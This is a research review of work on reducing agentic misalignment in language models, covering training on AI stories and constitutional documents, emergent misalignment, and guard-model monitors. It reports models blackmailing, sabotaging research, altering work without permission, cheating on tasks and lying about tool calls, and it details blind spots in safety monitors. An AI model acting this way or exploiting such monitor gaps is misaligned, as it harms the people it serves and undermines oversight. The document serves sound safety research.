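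They now think the third is largely responsible. On this account, the model treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story would, because its training data included plenty of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This would fit with safety training having tied good behaviour mainly to the character called Claude, though the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

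The team also tried to change the expectations from pretraining directly. They trained a base model, which has had no fine-tuning, on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should think and behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved less in the tests than one that had not been trained on the stories.

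Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a scaled-down run of the later training stages on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early. If the safety training had been accidentally rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen, so this result counts against the first hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about the second, because the run concentrated on alignment data and was unlikely to reveal harm from training in other skills. The success of the stories doesn't show which hypothesis is right either, since they might counteract a bad habit wherever it came from.

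### Refusals, reasons and advice

Filling this gap with training data similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of Claude's responses to these scenarios, keeping only those in which it did not choose the unethical option. Average misbehaviour in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even worse.

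The team then added instructions to the prompt Claude used to produce the responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The responses still avoided the harmful act, but more of them discussed the ethics of the situation. This discussion was part of the visible answer because the team had switched off the model's separate reasoning. With the best instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

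In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than Claude faces the ethical problem. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice. In one example, the user runs cybersecurity for a power grid, where automatic defences need human approval before they may affect more than 10% of the network's capacity. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, and the user asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number, says the decision belongs with the operations teams, the company's leadership and perhaps regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

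| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, harmful act avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched a test-like dataset 28 times its size. More importantly, the model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where the test-like data had brought little improvement. Anthropic saw a similar difference between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on data close to a test can therefore stop the test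 from revealing misbehaviour without much reducing that misbehaviour elsewhere.

To prepare the advice data, Claude wrote and revised users' questions, answered them, and then rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. In an ablation, the researchers left out one step at a time. When Claude did not revise the questions, misbehaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When it did not rewrite the answers, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training, so the unusual setting was of little use by itself.

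Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrations of good behaviour. The results fit this, but no experiment varied the reasons alone, and rewriting an answer can also improve its judgement, tone and thoroughness. Adding just any kind of reasoning is not enough, since Ren and colleagues found that long mathematical solutions made models comply with harmful requests more often.

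### Documents, unused tools and reinforcement learning

If the advice worked by teaching principles, teaching the constitution should help too. The team generated blog posts, podcast transcripts, reports and other documents about it, and trained models on these before any chat data. This is a kind of mid-training, although Anthropic calls it synthetic document fine-tuning. Together with stories about well-behaved AIs, the documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more facts about the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorise its wording. But they still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

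In another experiment, the researchers kept the requests in the safety training the same but changed the text around them. Most of the reinforcement-learning tasks in the original mix contained a harmful request and little else. The researchers added longer, more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. With these tasks in the mix, misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell faster during training. The researchers call the improvement small but significant in the results section, which is more cautious than the "substantially reduced" in the introduction. Since the tools and the instructions changed together, the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed. It is still an easy way to add variety, comparable to the artificial camera views that helped Xing and colleagues' robot.

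To test whether later training erases early gains, the team took four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end, and behaviour also continued to improve. However, the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether the gains would survive long training in mathematics and programming.

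According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, was trained on scenarios similar to the test, so its score is weak evidence of generalisation. Later models did not have that training, but their pretraining text may include discussions of the test. The 2026 experiments avoided this problem by using models from before the test was published.

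Later Claude models behaved less well in new scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put recent models from several developers into a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Several later Claude models blocked or altered the work without permission, though they told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged the work secretly, but none of these Claude models did. The researchers searched for scenarios that produce failures, so the results show weaknesses but don't measure how often they would appear in ordinary use.

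### OpenAI's stories about good and bad AIs

Two months before Anthropic's report, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar idea that mostly failed. The team took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 generated documents (about 340 million tokens), such as stories, news articles and lecture transcripts, in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI behaves badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

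On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the training documents, the model trained on documents about good AIs gave the most aligned answers of the three, and the one trained on documents about bad AIs gave the fewest, as expected. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less like the training documents.

In most of the chat tests, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did about equally well. Both did at least as well as the model trained without such documents, and the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent for the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. In the agentic tests, which measured secret rule-breaking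 and cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The blackmail test was an exception. OpenAI ran a slightly adapted version and counted it among the chat tests. The model trained on good AIs did better on it than the one trained on bad AIs, and both did clearly better than the one trained on neither. The two companies' results therefore point in the same direction on the scenario that Anthropic studied most.

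The comparison also shows that Anthropic's work lacks a control. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on stories about well-behaved AIs with models trained on no stories, but did not test stories about badly behaved AIs. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the stories being about AIs rather than from the example those AIs set. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what makes a story effective.

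### Why the results differ

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that later safety training matters. The researchers trained models on generated texts about a model spec, a document like Claude's constitution, and then fine-tuned them on short chats that followed the spec. Three of the researchers also worked on Anthropic's study, but the experiments used open models.

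In a toy experiment, documents explaining a model's preferences determined which value it adopted from the same examples. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, which fitted a liking for either affordable things or American things. One copy had first been trained on documents that gave affordability as the reason, and the other on documents that gave a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

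Li and colleagues then tested for agentic misalignment after fine-tuning on chats without tools. Combining documents with chats cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, chats in which the model reasoned about the spec before answering reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. Neither the documents nor the chats alone came close to the combination. But with enough chats that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero without the documents, so in that model the documents mainly reduced the number of chats needed.

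| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Smaller and medium-sized Claude models | Similar to o4-mini | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B |
| Documents | Discussions of the constitution, and stories | Fictional scenarios about AIs' choices | Discussions of a model spec |
| Later training | General chats with some safety data; in one experiment, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Mathematics, programming and reasoning, no safety data | Chats that follow the spec |
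| Effect in agentic tests | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | No significant average difference | Misbehaviour fell to 5% and 7% |

OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. If documents work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later examples, leaving it out removed most of their benefit. The long training in reasoning may also have erased the effect. The kind of document probably matters too, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because many of OpenAI's texts also explained why the AI had rejected the worse option. The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, since Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens.

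In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an independent study, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can undo the documents' effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter with rules about qualifications and fair turns or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

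The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before. Chat tests alone would have missed the change, just as they had not revealed how Claude 4 would act with tools.

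Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Compliance rose less when the documents described the clauses without showing an AI applying them. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a third model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

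Most of these results come from a single run per condition in a simple game, and the researchers expect large developers to have better methods. Still, in a mixture with thousands of sources, 2% of the examples could easily conflict with the developer's intentions. That would be a problem even for a model that had learned those intentions well in mid-training.

### Rewarding good behaviour in one subject

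OpenAI had more success when it trained for good behaviour during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated difficult conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. These conversations made up 5% of the training mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same compute, but trained only on the standard mixture.

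The model trained on traits did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests, with an average improvement of 9.1 points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model became less deceptive when using tools, although none of the added training had rewarded good behaviour in tool use.

In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This transfer from a single field contrasts with Chen and colleagues' finding that covering more domains helped tool-using agents more than adding examples did. Honesty may carry over more easily than skill with an unfamiliar tool. However, both experiments also tested fields that pretraining had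 already covered.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Similarly, in the ablation of Claude's advice data, good questions had little effect without carefully rewritten answers.

Some of the gain could have come from refusing more requests. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% in the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But the new model was still better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user conversations, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to recognise artificial tests.

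### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also became worse in ways unrelated to programming. Such models may give harmful advice or deceive users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The bad behaviour spread far beyond the training examples, unlike Claude 4's good behaviour in chat, which on Anthropic's account did not extend far enough into agentic settings.

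One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. Marks and colleagues (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Training examples in which an assistant quietly writes insecure code fit a careless or malicious character better than a helpful one. The easiest way for the model to learn them may be to adopt more of that character, including its behaviour on other subjects.

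Jagadeesh and colleagues review evidence for this from models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activity that correspond to toxic characters, and pushing the activity along them made the model misbehave across many tasks. Dupré la Tour (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad advice weakened features associated with a helpful assistant, and that strengthening those features again restored good behaviour. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but they don't show that every case of emergent misalignment works this way. The starting checkpoint also matters, since the same insecure code had different effects on Wen and colleagues' OLMo 3 checkpoints.

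Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem if its tasks have loopholes. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) took models that already had information about ways to cheat and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. Around the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

Wichers and colleagues introduced a simple remedy in 2025 called inoculation prompting. The prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training but not when the model is used. The model can then learn to misbehave on request rather than become a character that misbehaves unprompted. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this also reduced the wider harm from learning to cheat. In September 2026, O'Brien and colleagues reported that mid-training can influence which properties a model generalises from later training. Baines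 and colleagues note that their results were sensitive to the training configuration and to cues in the context.

Training for good traits may also offer some protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell on tests outside medicine. On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning and by 0.08 for the model trained on traits. On questions about the model's own goals and preferences, the scores fell by 0.46 and 0.07, respectively. Both models became much worse at medicine itself. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the protection could come from any long reinforcement learning rather than from the traits.

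### Monitors for failures that training did not cover

Developers also use guard models, separate classifiers that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. These can also miss kinds of failure that their training data didn't cover. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on conversations that excluded seven known kinds of failure, then tested them on those failures. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations, a guard model with 9 billion parameters caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but on average only 38.8% of those showing the excluded kinds of failure.

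The classifier caught none of the insecure code, which came from Betley and colleagues' training set. It also missed almost every case in which an assistant lied about a failed tool call. In the classifier's training data, tool calls always succeeded and the conversations containing them were safe, so it had learned to treat any tool call as a sign that a conversation was safe.

To find out whether more variety would help, the researchers added the other kinds of failure to the training data. Some kinds resemble each other, and a guard model might improve simply because a new training set contains something close to the test. They therefore compared two arrangements for each held-out failure i. In the first, six guard models each trained on the basic data plus one of the other failures. A conversation x counted as caught if any of them flagged it:

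caught = S_j(x) > t_j for at least one j ≠ i,

where S_j is the score from the guard model trained on failure j, and t_j is its threshold. In the second arrangement, a single guard model trained on all six other failures together. If it catches more than the six separate ones combined, the variety has taught it something that no single addition could.

This clearly happened for some failures, including scheming and hidden tool use, but for most the two arrangements did about equally well. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone. However, the comparison may be slightly unfair to varied data, because six guard models that each raise false alarms on 1% of safe conversations can together raise them on up to 6%, which makes it easier for the group to catch unsafe ones.

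They propose adding detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data, whether or not they look unsafe. This raised average detection of the unfamiliar failures from 38.8% to 45.7%, but it also flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. One version used a single detector, which measured how unusual the guard model's internal activity was. Adding 20 Swahili examples to that detector's data cut these false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average detection unchanged at 44.8%.
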